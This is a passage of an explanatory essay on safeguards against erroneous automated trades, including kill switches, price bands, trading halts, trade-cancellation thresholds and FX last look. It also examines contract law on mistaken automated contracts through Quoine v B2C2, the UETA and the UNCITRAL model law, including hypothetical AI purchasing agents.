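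The EU imposes similar duties through MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, and a more detailed regulation, RTS 6. The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, a reference page for programmers, lists two of the required checks, which are maximum order values and price collars that block or cancel orders outside set prices. Under RTS 6, after a program has run the same strategy a preset number of times, the firm's system must also disable it until a designated employee turns it back on.

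RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), also requires "kill functionality", which means a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders on every trading venue it uses. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, adds that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all the orders or any subset.

A kill switch doesn't undo completed trades. A firm that has bought a million shares by mistake still owns them, and cancelling all its orders would also withdraw any it had placed to sell those shares. Cancelling only some orders helps, provided somebody knows which ones are faulty.

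The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues themselves to limit how many orders each member can send per second. In 2021, Citigroup's runaway router sent about 600 orders a second. A limit of 50 a second would have cut that flow by more than 90%.

### Price bands and five-minute pauses

If a bad order gets past the broker, the exchange may still refuse to execute it at an extreme price. US exchanges do this through the limit up-limit down plan, which they designed after the flash crash. The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019.

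The plan sets a price band around each share's reference price, normally its average trade price over the previous five minutes. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that the reference price changes at most every 30 seconds, and only if the new figure differs by at least 1%. The width of the band depends on the share's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the shares in two indexes of large companies, the S&P 500 and Russell 1000, and some exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 contains most other listed shares and funds.

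| Previous closing price | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% either side | 10% either side |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% either side | 20% either side |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for Tier 1 and for cheaper Tier 2 shares.

In the flash-crash example, an investor's market order to sell 1,000 shares met ordinary bids for only 500. If this is a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $40, its band runs from $38 to $42. The first 500 shares still sell for $19,990, but the remaining 500 can't trade against the one-cent bid.

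Exchanges differ in how they handle the rest of such an order. Suppose this exchange offers the remaining 500 shares at $38, the bottom of the band. The share then enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If a buyer takes all 500 at $38, trading continues and the investor receives $38,990 in total instead of $19,995. If the offer is still there after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the company pauses trading for five minutes. According to the LULD Plan website, that exchange can extend the pause by another five.

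A limit state also begins when the best bid reaches the top of the band. In either direction, the pause gives traders time to decide whether the price moved by mistake or in response to news. If the share is worth less, trading can reopen at a lower price, with a new band around it.

The LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, so about nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. An average day had 43 pauses, mostly in smaller companies' shares, among more than 10,000 securities. The counts don't separate mistakes from real changes in value, so they don't measure how many bad trades the plan prevented.

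Like the 2010 limits on market makers' quotes, the bands can move down with a falling price. A Tier 1 share that falls steadily by 1.5% a minute stays within 5% of its five-minute average, so it could lose about a quarter of its value in 20 minutes without triggering a pause. This is partly deliberate, since prices have to be able to move, but a program that sells gradually can do a lot of damage inside the bands. The plan also excludes options, where Goldman's $1 orders traded.

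### Overnight trading

Several US exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of total volume in the second quarter of 2026. Because so few orders are waiting at night, a large order can move the price further than it would during the day.

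The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) provides for price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The bands are based on two reference prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is normally 20% below the lower reference price, and the upper band 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $40 and its last such trade is at $44, it can trade overnight between $32 and $52.80. The bands are wider in percentage terms for low-priced shares, because each band must be at least $3 from its reference price if the share closed at $1 or more. A $5 share can trade between $2 and $8.

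When a share reaches a price band at night, the exchange that lists it can decide to halt trading, but there is no automatic pause. Halted trading doesn't resume until after the overnight session. The SEC approved this as a first phase, and the exchanges will propose permanent rules once they have data.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) explains that Nasdaq has also barred unpriced orders at night as a further protection. The exchange's bands are so wide that a customer's own limit may be much tighter.

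### Halts for the whole market

Separate halts apply when the whole market falls, as measured by the S&P 500's decline from the previous day's close against fixed thresholds.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | If the index closed at 6,000 the day before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt in all shares, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

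In May 2010, a market-wide trading halt required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow. The flash crash didn't quite reach that threshold, so trading continued in shares priced at one cent. A later threshold of 7% stopped trading on four days in March 2020, when the pandemic caused heavy selling.

A market-wide halt can't protect against one bad order, because an absurd trade in a single share hardly moves the index. But it stops trading in all shares at once, which avoids a problem that can arise when only some are paused.

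### Cancelling a trade afterwards

Before the price bands existed, exchanges protected against absurd trades mainly by cancelling them. After complaints about the 60% cutoff in the flash crash, the SEC approved rules in September 2010 that set the cancellation thresholds in advance and left officials less discretion.

Nasdaq (2022) sets out the thresholds, which other US exchanges share. They are based on how far a trade's price was from a reference price, usually the price of the previous trade.

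| Reference price or event | Regular hours, shares outside the price-band plan | Before and after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

If a share last traded at $40 and somebody sells it by mistake for $36 in the evening, the sale qualifies for cancellation. In an event affecting 20 or more securities, the price would have to be $28 or lower. In the flash crash, the cutoff for the same share would have been $16.

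A broker normally has 30 minutes to complain, and the exchange usually decides within another 30. An SEC order describes an older rule that let traders complain at any time on the same day, which gave them a free option. Someone who had bought a $40 share for $44 by mistake could wait until the afternoon, keep the trade if the price had risen above $44, and complain if it hadn't. The shorter deadline makes this option much less valuable. Nasdaq also prevents traders from unilaterally withdrawing a complaint once it has notified the other side, and charges $250 for each unsuccessful complaint after the second in a month.

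The thresholds for cancelling trades are based on price, so they rarely help someone who trades far too much at ordinary prices. After Knight Capital's accident in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks.

In 2022 exchanges further narrowed the rules for cancelling trades. NYSE Arca argued in its Federal Register notice (2022) that price bands give better protection because they prevent bad trades. Trades inside the bands during regular hours now normally stand, and this was still the case in July 2026, according to the Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026). Exchanges can still review a trade if the price-band plan doesn't cover the share, the bands were unavailable, or a system fault let the trade through. They can also review some trades that relied on a wrong reference price.

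This makes the broker's checks more important. Suppose a share has a reference price of $100 and somebody mistakenly buys 100,000 shares at $104. The trade is inside the $95 to $105 band, so the exchange allows it and won't cancel it. The buyer has overpaid by about $400,000. A 3% check at the broker would have blocked the order, but the 5% check in the Nasdaq Texas case would have let it through.

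### Does cancellation reward carelessness?

Cancelling a trade returns money to the person who made the mistake and takes the trade away from someone who may have done nothing wrong. A buyer who has already resold the shares can end up owing them. Trading firms feared this during the flash crash.

Cancelling trades also weakens a firm's incentive to prevent accidents. Goldman's 2013 error cost it $38 million, but could have cost $500 million if exchanges had not cancelled and repriced trades. If a firm faced a 1% chance of such an accident each year, a control that eliminated the risk would be worth up to $5 million a year to the firm if trades stood, but only $380,000 if they were cancelled and repriced.

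A defender of cancellation can reply that most people who buy a $40 share for one cent know something has gone wrong and lose only a windfall when the trade is cancelled. If every such trade stood, a single typing error could bankrupt a broker and harm customers who had no part in it. Market makers would also have to charge more to cover the risk of their own mistakes.

Fixing the thresholds in advance answers much of the complaint about good faith, since a buyer can work out whether a trade is likely to stand. It does less to address carelessness, and it can leave a firm better off making a larger mistake than a smaller one. With a 10% threshold, a firm that mistakenly sells 10,000 shares worth $40 each at $36.10 loses $39,000, but if it sells them at $20, it can have the trade cancelled and get all the shares back.

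Repricing avoids this jump. An exchange could change the $20 sale to $36, so the seller would lose $40,000 and the buyer would still get the shares cheaply. The seller would still have a reason to be careful, and a buyer who had resold the shares wouldn't have to replace them. But the buyer might have to pay much more than it agreed to, and could lose money if it had resold at $30. Preventing the trade is better for both sides, which supports the exchanges' move towards price bands.

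### Last look in currency trading

Much currency trading takes place directly between dealers and customers, with no exchange to refuse or cancel a trade. Many dealers instead reserve a right called last look. After a customer accepts the quoted price, the dealer has a short time, often a fraction of a second, to accept or reject the trade.

The FX Global Code, a voluntary set of principles from central banks and market participants, allows last look as a way to control risk. The dealer can check that the trade details are valid, that the customer has enough credit, and that the quoted price still matches the market. It should not use last look to learn what customers want when it does not intend to trade. It also generally should not use the information in a customer's request to trade while deciding whether to accept that request. Dealers should disclose how price moves in each direction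 affect their decision.

Critics object that last look turns a firm quote into an option for the dealer. Suppose a customer agrees to buy €1 million at $1.1000 per euro. While the dealer decides whether to accept, the market price is equally likely to rise to $1.1002 or fall to $1.0998. If the quote were firm, the dealer would lose $200 when the price rose and gain $200 when it fell, for an average of zero. By rejecting the trade whenever the price rises, the dealer gains $100 on average. The customer gets the trade only when the price has fallen, and otherwise has to buy elsewhere at the higher price.

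A dealer that rejects large moves in both directions gets no such advantage in this example. The code requires disclosure of one-sided rejection but doesn't ban it. In 2015 New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million over its use of last look. The bank's system had automatically rejected trades that became unprofitable during the delay, and staff had given customers vague or misleading explanations.

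Dealers have a reasonable case for some form of last look, which lets them reject a trade after a customer accepts their quote. A bank willing to sell €1 million may show that offer on ten platforms, and fast traders could accept all ten, for a total of €10 million, before the bank can update its price. Without last look, it might offer less on each platform or widen its spreads. Copeland and Galai model a market maker's quote as a free option for customers, and last look reduces the value of that option.

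The imaginary laboratory could have used the same right to reject the order for 300 samples, but then its posted price would not have been guaranteed, just as it isn't when a clerk takes orders. If the laboratory could reject only orders that exceed its capacity, it would be protected and its price would still be firm for everyone else.

### How the controls have failed

On 24 August 2015, trading pauses in individual securities made it harder to price exchange-traded funds. The S&P 500 fell about 5% at the open after Chinese shares dropped sharply. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 funds and company shares that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025.

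Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund holds $40 of shares but trades at $35, a firm can buy the fund and sell the shares, which pushes the two prices together. That morning many shares opened late or were paused, so firms couldn't be sure what the holdings were worth and couldn't always sell them to offset their risk. Some firms stopped buying the funds. About one in five exchange-traded products fell by 20% or more at their lowest point, compared with about one in twenty company shares.

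Each pause may have been sensible for the security it covered, but together the pauses removed the prices traders needed to value the funds. A purchasing system could have the same problem if it blocked suppliers one by one and used the remaining suppliers' prices to judge what was reasonable.

On 3 June 2024, the price bands failed because of a fault in the system that publishes them, affecting about 40 securities on the New York Stock Exchange. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which had closed at more than $600,000, traded at $185.10, a fall of over 99%. The exchange halted trading and later cancelled the trades at those prices.

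Some people lost money trying to buy at the $185 price. Interactive Brokers told investors that its customers had placed market orders during the halt, presumably expecting to pay about that much. When trading resumed, their orders helped drive the price as high as about $741,000. The exchange refused to cancel the purchases, and Interactive Brokers took over many of them from its customers, losing about $48 million. A limit of even $1,000 on each order would have prevented the loss. An AI agent that sends a market order for an apparent bargain could make the same mistake.

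A deterrent price can also put the price bands in the wrong place. In one example from the Federal Register notice, a large buy order pushes a $20 share to the top of its band, $22, and trading pauses. The buyer then cancels the order, leaving nothing to match in the reopening auction. The only remaining quote is an old one with a bid of $10 and an ask of $90. Under the plan, the midpoint, $50, becomes the new reference price and the band becomes $45 to $55, which allows trades at $50 but not at $20. The exchange can later change the reference price to $22 and cancel trades made too far from it, but only if an official notices that $50 was wrong.

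### Rushing to trade before a halt

A halt could make a fall worse if traders hurry to sell before it starts. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Subrahmanyam used a model to show that traders who fear being unable to trade later may bring their orders forward. Prices then move faster towards the threshold, which researchers call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar result in a model of the whole market, where the halt raises volatility and so makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

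Evidence from real markets that price limits draw prices toward them is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied trading on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which capped how far each share's price could move in a day. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they fell faster as they approached the lower limit. The study therefore gives only weak support to the usual worry, that a lower limit will speed up panic selling.

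China's experience in January 2016 fits the worry better. Its new rules halted the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day of trading under the rules and again three days later, when it was open for less than half an hour in total. Regulators then suspended the rules. The small gap between the thresholds gave traders a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, although prices might have fallen just as far without any halts.

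Trading programs can calculate their distance from a threshold continuously, so a rush to trade before a halt could develop faster among them than among people, but a program that doesn't account for halts wouldn't join it. Studies of human trading therefore give only a rough idea of what AI agents would do near a published limit.

### What the controls depend on

These protections need a reliable reference price, a venue that can refuse a trade, and someone with the power to cancel one. The reference price must come from outside the suspect order or quote. Such a price is usually easy to find for a widely traded share. There may be no comparable price for the laboratory's rush test, and $5,000 would pass a check against the laboratory's own price list.

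The venue has to be able to stop an order before it becomes binding. MakerDAO had a price feed in March 2020, but its auction programs didn't use the feed to reject near-zero bids. Cancelling a trade also requires an authority that both sides have accepted in advance. Members of an exchange agree to its rules when they join. Amazon had similar power over orders on its site in 2014, but only until the goods shipped.

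Most contracts outside exchanges have none of these protections. The laboratory can build its own ordering software to block or pause orders, but once an order is binding, the laboratory can normally get out of it only if the contract allows it, the customer agrees, or a court intervenes.

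## When an automated acceptance is legally binding

Courts rarely undo a contract just because the price was absurd. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a trading program had sold ether for about 250 times its market price. The price came from a filler value that the programmer had never seriously expected anyone to pay. The exchange cancelled the trades the next day, and the Singapore Court of Appeal held that it had broken its contract. The judges knew of no earlier case that had applied the law of mistake to trading programs.

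### Why B2C2's program had a price of ten bitcoin

B2C2 was a market maker on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading program, which ran with very little human supervision. To price the ether it was selling, the program read the 20 best sell orders on the exchange, ignored the very small ones and calculated a starting price. Later steps adjusted that price, each using the previous step's result. If there were no orders, the first step would produce nothing and the later ones would fail.

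Boonen wanted the program to keep running when that happened rather than stop, so he had it always add a made-up price, the deep price, to its internal copy of the order book. On a normal day the deep price made no difference. The program seems to have regularly sent orders at deep prices to the exchange, but other traders ignored them because better prices were available.

The deep price for selling ether started as a very large number. Boonen cut it to 50 bitcoin per ether and then, in June 2016, to 10. The earlier figures had applied to every currency pair B2C2 traded, and he wanted one suited to each. He also wanted a price that an exchange's software wouldn't reject and that B2C2 wouldn't regret. Like the garage with its inflated same-day price, B2C2 didn't expect to sell at that price but would be happy to. The program limited how much ether it would sell in one order, but not how many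 bitcoin a buyer might pay.

The trial judge found that Boonen knew these orders could reach the exchange but never saw a real possibility that anyone would fill them. The judge called the programming opportunistic, though not sinister.

### From a password change to 13 trades

Quoine ran the exchange and made about 98% of the market-making trades on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update its quoting program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The setting that would have triggered a warning was switched off.

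Over the next six days, trading gradually used up the old orders. This affected customers who had borrowed to trade, because the exchange's software kept estimating whether they could repay, based on what it would cost to close their positions using the orders then on the book. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. Late on 19 April, so few sell orders were left that the estimated cost of buying the ether back became extremely high. The software classified both customers as at risk of default and placed market orders to buy ether for them without asking them.

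Pulsar's purchases began at about 0.039 bitcoin per ether, close to the market rate of 0.04. Once Quoine's old orders were gone, the price rose as high as 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 p.m., B2C2's program, which now had too little market data, offered ether at 10 and 9.99999 bitcoin, and the forced purchases went through at those prices.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin, though the ether was worth only about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate. At the $1,200 per bitcoin that B2C2's software used, that was $3.7 million for about $15,000 of ether. The buyers didn't have that much bitcoin. Pulsar's account held about 13.5, but the exchange's software didn't check whether customers could pay, so it took more than 3,000 and left the balance negative.

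At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen e-mailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

### Why Quoine's terms didn't help

Quoine's user agreement stated that once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this term bound only its customers, but the court found nothing in the wording that exempted Quoine.

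Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades. The statement warned that Quoine might cancel a transaction made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the warning had never become part of the contract. Quoine could change its terms without each customer's consent, but customers needed a reasonable way to find out about the changes. Quoine had only uploaded a page that looked like a summary of risks.

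The clause would have failed anyway, because the court read it as covering only prices that the exchange's own system had got wrong, and B2C2's program had produced the price it was designed to produce. The judges also would not let Quoine cancel trades simply because it considered them unreasonable. US exchanges avoid disputes over what is unreasonable by publishing numerical thresholds for cancelling trades.

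### Mistakes about terms and mistakes about circumstances

That left the law of mistake, which in Singapore offers two ways out of a contract. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules that courts developed to prevent injustice, the mistaken side can set the contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably.

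In the English case *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound, although earlier negotiations and trade custom had used a price per piece. There are about three skins to a pound, so the sellers were asking for roughly a third of what they intended. The judge decided that the buyer could not reasonably have supposed that the offer expressed the sellers' real intention, so the buyer couldn't enforce it.

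*Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005) applied the same idea to a website. An online shop in Singapore accidentally listed a laser printer worth S$3,854 at S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, and the shop's software confirmed the orders automatically. At the correct price, the printers would have cost about S$6.2 million instead of S$106,000. The courts found that all six had known about the error, so the contracts were void.

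Both cases protect a seller who states the wrong number from a buyer who notices the error. The Amazon sellers whose stock sold for a penny in 2014 could have made a similar argument against any buyer who knew the price was a mistake, though suing over each item would hardly have been worthwhile.

A deterrent price is different because the person who sets it means to quote that number. The laboratory's manager intended to charge $5,000 and to pay $5,000 for each late result. The manager wrongly believed that nobody would place a large order, and the law generally doesn't release people from contracts because of errors of that kind. The classic authority is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), which concerned a sale of oats. A buyer who wrongly thinks the oats are old must still pay for them, even if the seller realises what the buyer thinks. The buyer is excused only if the seller knows that the buyer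 believes the contract promises old oats.

In a later English case, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), one company settled a claim for too little because its employee had the wrong date for the unloading of a ship. The court held the settlement binding even though the other side had noticed the error and said nothing. On the same reasoning, a customer who could see that the manager had misjudged demand would be entitled to place the order.

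### The majority's approach

Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal decided that the mistake in *Quoine* was also about circumstances. The exchange's software had placed orders to buy ether at the best available price, B2C2's program had offered it at 10 bitcoin, and both had worked as programmed. Pulsar had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would either function properly or stop trading.

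This was probably enough to defeat the common-law argument. But Singapore's courts hadn't settled whether equity covers mistakes about circumstances, so the judges also considered what B2C2 had known. The trades happened near midnight with nobody watching, and a program has no knowledge in the legal sense. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input. The majority held that a court should look at what the programmer of such a program knew.

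The test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that nobody would take the offer except by mistake, and meant to profit from that. It covers what the programmer knew and intended from the writing of the program until the contract forms, so a programmer who learns of a fault during that time and leaves the program running to profit from it can't plead ignorance.

The majority concluded that Boonen neither knew this nor should have known it. He would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" that began with Quoine's quoting program and ended with forced purchases at his deep price. His e-mail didn't count against him because he wrote it after the trades. The judges thought it helped him, if anything, because someone who had planned to profit from a breakdown wouldn't have reported it.

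Quoine wanted the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through programs. They hadn't negotiated a right to "review, confirm or invalidate" the results, as a currency dealer does by reserving last look, and the judges refused to give them one afterwards.

Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, although the court rejected a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself because its price had risen so much since the trades. He had left the amount of compensation for a later hearing.

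The decision gives a programmer who wants to keep windfalls from deterrent prices some reason not to think about who might pay them. Boonen's belief that nobody would accept the price helped B2C2 keep its claim to the money. If he had thought harder about who would pay 250 times the market rate, he might have concluded that only somebody making a mistake would, and B2C2's position would have been weaker.

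### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that Quoine's terms didn't allow it to cancel the trades. He also agreed that the contracts weren't void at common law, because nobody had been mistaken about a term. But he would have let Quoine set them aside in equity.

He objected that the majority judged B2C2's knowledge by what Boonen believed when he wrote the code, months before the trades. When two people trade, a court considers what each knew about the market at the time. A buyer with that knowledge can tell that "per pound" must be a slip for "per piece". Under the majority's test, Quoine could win only by showing that Boonen had foreseen that night's events, which was impossible, or that he believed no sale at the deep price could ever have an innocent cause.

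Mance's own test was whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened could have thought it was anything other than a fundamental error. He thought it obvious that none could. Boonen had said that the deep price was there for "unfathomable" market events, but no such event had occurred. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could quickly have seen that prices elsewhere were normal. Boonen had also blamed a database breakdown in an e-mail that the trial judge hadn't mentioned.

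Mance wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." In his view, people who trade through programs accept some risks, but not the risk of being held to a deal that anyone could see came from a malfunction.

He also answered several objections. Quoine had been careless, but he didn't think its errors were bad enough to justify a loss of perhaps millions of dollars and a matching windfall for B2C2. The same thing could have happened without carelessness, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable. Quoine could have written better terms, but so could many people whom the law of mistake protects. The test was hypothetical, but courts already interpret contracts by considering what a reasonable person would have understood.

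Mance preferred equity partly because a court applying it can refuse to set aside a contract when doing so would harm somebody else, such as an innocent third party who bought the bitcoin before anyone noticed the problem. B2C2's program had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this should prevent a reversal.

Finally, he didn't think Quoine had to show that B2C2 had done anything wrong to bring about the trades. He thought it was unconscionable enough for B2C2 to keep money that it had immediately recognised as the result of a major error.

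### Testing the two approaches

The table applies both approaches to five situations. Only the second situation is the actual case, and the answers for the other four are inferences from the judges' reasoning.

| Situation | Majority | Lord Mance |
|---|---|---|
| A real market shock leads someone to pay the deep price | Binding | Binding |
| A fault leads to the trade, and the programmer hadn't planned for it | Binding | Can be set aside |
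| The programmer chose the price to profit from other people's faults | Open to challenge | Can be set aside |
| The programmer learns of the fault and leaves the program running to profit | Open to challenge | Can be set aside |
| A customer orders 300 rush samples on the laboratory's posted terms | Binding | Probably binding |

The judges disagree only about an accident that nobody planned to exploit. That is also the most likely case for a deterrent price, because the person who sets it hardly considers that anyone might accept it.

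The main advantage of the majority's approach is certainty. B2C2's program could resell the bitcoin within minutes because the trades were final. Under Mance's test, a trader might have to wait for an investigation into why a price had moved. During the flash crash, one cent was obviously the wrong price for a $40 share, but a buyer at $15 couldn't have known how much of the fall came from panic and how much from faulty systems. A court might have struggled to separate the two years later.

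The majority's decision also put the cost on Quoine, the firm best placed to prevent the accident. Quoine could have avoided it by updating one program, checking customers' balances or refusing trades far from the market price, none of which B2C2 controlled.

On the other hand, the majority's main test is very hard for the mistaken party to meet. Even if 999 out of 1,000 acceptances at some price would come from faults, the programmer can truthfully point to the one that wouldn't. Elsewhere in the judgment, the majority softened this test and considered it enough that a programmer foresaw, or should have foreseen, that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. A case would then depend mostly on the programmer's purpose, which is hard to prove from a number in a program.

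Mance's answer seems fairer for the trades of 19 April, since B2C2 itself had diagnosed a breakdown within hours. As a general rule, though, his test works well only for extreme cases. A cancellation threshold that both sides had accepted beforehand would have reversed the April trades without making less extreme ones uncertain.

### When nobody could foresee what the program would do

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. However, Boonen's ability to work out what B2C2's program would do mattered more than the program's repeatability. Even if an AI model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, its developer may be unable to predict that answer.

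Suppose an AI purchasing agent, told only to find good deals on office equipment, had found the S$66 printers and ordered 1,606 while its owner was asleep. The company that trained the model knew nothing about the shop. If a court looked only for a human who knew about the error, it might find nobody, and the owner could keep printers that the six human buyers couldn't. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik warned after the trial in *Quoine* that testing for knowledge only at the moment the contract forms would make anyone who trades through a program immune from the doctrine of mistake.

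A court could examine the owner's instructions instead. An owner who told the agent to search for pricing errors would have trouble denying knowledge of them, but an instruction to "find good deals" would be little evidence of that knowledge.

The agent's own records might be better evidence of whether the buyer knew the price was a mistake. An AI agent may write out its reasoning as it works, and it could note that the price is obviously a mistake. If a human employee had written that while placing the order, a court would usually treat the employer as knowing it too. Courts would have to extend that rule to cover AI agents, because the law treats software as a tool rather than a person.

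Mance's test is easier to apply to AI because a court can use it even when no person saw the order. The court would consider what a reasonable person would have thought of an order for 1,606 printers at S$66, regardless of what happened inside the model. As agents get better at spotting errors, their owners may also find it harder to argue that they had no means of knowing about a mistake.

Businesses have had less success disowning what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot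 was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given him wrong information and he had reasonably relied on it, so the case didn't decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. Moffatt had no reason to doubt what he read, whereas a customer who persuades a chatbot to offer a car for a dollar would find it much harder to show reasonable reliance.

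California has since barred a similar defence by law. From January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability there by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Electronic agents in US law

American statutes allowed contracts between programs long before current AI agents existed. Nearly every state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Section 14, enacted in Maine as *Automated transaction* (Maine Legislature), allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions. An order that an AI agent places overnight can therefore be binding even if both owners are asleep.

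Section 10 gives limited protection against errors. Under the version in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the result if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, return or destroy, as instructed, whatever they received, and not have benefited from it. The D.C. Code bars the parties from removing this protection by agreement.

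A shopper who types 300 instead of 3 on a site with no confirmation page could use this rule. The laboratory couldn't use it, because it isn't an individual and made no error in dealing with someone else's software. An owner whose AI agent orders 300 by mistake probably couldn't use it either, since the agent made the error.

Other errors fall under the general law of mistake, which is somewhat more generous to the mistaken party in the United States than in Singapore. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, covers mistakes about basic assumptions as well as mistakes about terms. A mistaken party who did not bear the risk of the mistake can escape the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Pulsar's assumption that the exchange was working might qualify.

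But the *Restatement* doesn't treat a wrong prediction as a mistake. The belief that nobody will ever accept a deterrent price is a prediction, so American law offers someone who sets such a price little more help than *Quoine* does.

### The UN's rule for unexpected outputs

The Model Law on Automated Contracting deals with AI more directly. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade-law commission, adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide for legislators. It covers both deterministic systems and systems whose output nobody can predict in a particular case. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another model law, intended to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts.

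Article 7 attributes a system's actions to whoever uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result isn't enough to shift responsibility. Article 8 is an optional exception for countries that want one. It prevents the other party from relying on a system's action if two conditions hold:

- the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
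- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose a shop that no longer wants to stock a printer cartridge lists it at $10,000, and a customer's AI agent, asked to replace the cartridge, buys one. The customer could hardly have expected that, and the shop should probably have known this. Under Article 8, the shop couldn't keep the money. Where a country adopts this rule, people who set deterrent prices can count less on keeping a windfall.

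Article 8 helps the laboratory much less, because it covers unexpected actions by a party's own system. The laboratory's software posted the manager's price and accepted orders, as the manager had set it up to do. The manager did not expect the customer to order 300, but that was the customer's decision. The manager might argue that the software acted unexpectedly by accepting the order, but that is hard to argue when the terms had no limit on quantity.

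It isn't clear that the rule would have changed the result in *Quoine*. Pulsar could not reasonably have expected the exchange's software to pay 10 bitcoin for one ether on its behalf. But nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades until morning, so whether B2C2 should have known this depends on the point that divided the judges. UNCITRAL considered specifying how to determine a user's state of mind, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

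Any agreement between the parties also overrides Article 8. The guide encourages them to agree in advance on what will happen after an unexpected output, and it specifically preserves trading platforms' rules for reversing erroneous trades.

### What an author can rely on

An author who wants to refuse large or strange orders should therefore put the refusal in the contract. If the laboratory's terms had limited rush orders to 20 samples a day, the manager wouldn't have needed to prove what anybody knew. The terms could also have made each order a request that became binding only when the laboratory confirmed it. That would have restored the clerk's chance to refuse, as long as the confirmation wasn't automatic too. Digilandmall's software confirmed the printer orders automatically, so the shop had to prove in court what six buyers had known when they ordered.

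Quoine's failure shows that customers have to receive notice of such a clause before they trade, and that it has to cover prices a program produces correctly as well as those caused by a malfunction. The clause also can't contradict another term, as a right to cancel trades contradicted Quoine's promise that they were irreversible. A numerical limit is safer than a word like "aberrant" because an AI agent can check a number before it orders, and both sides can check it afterwards.

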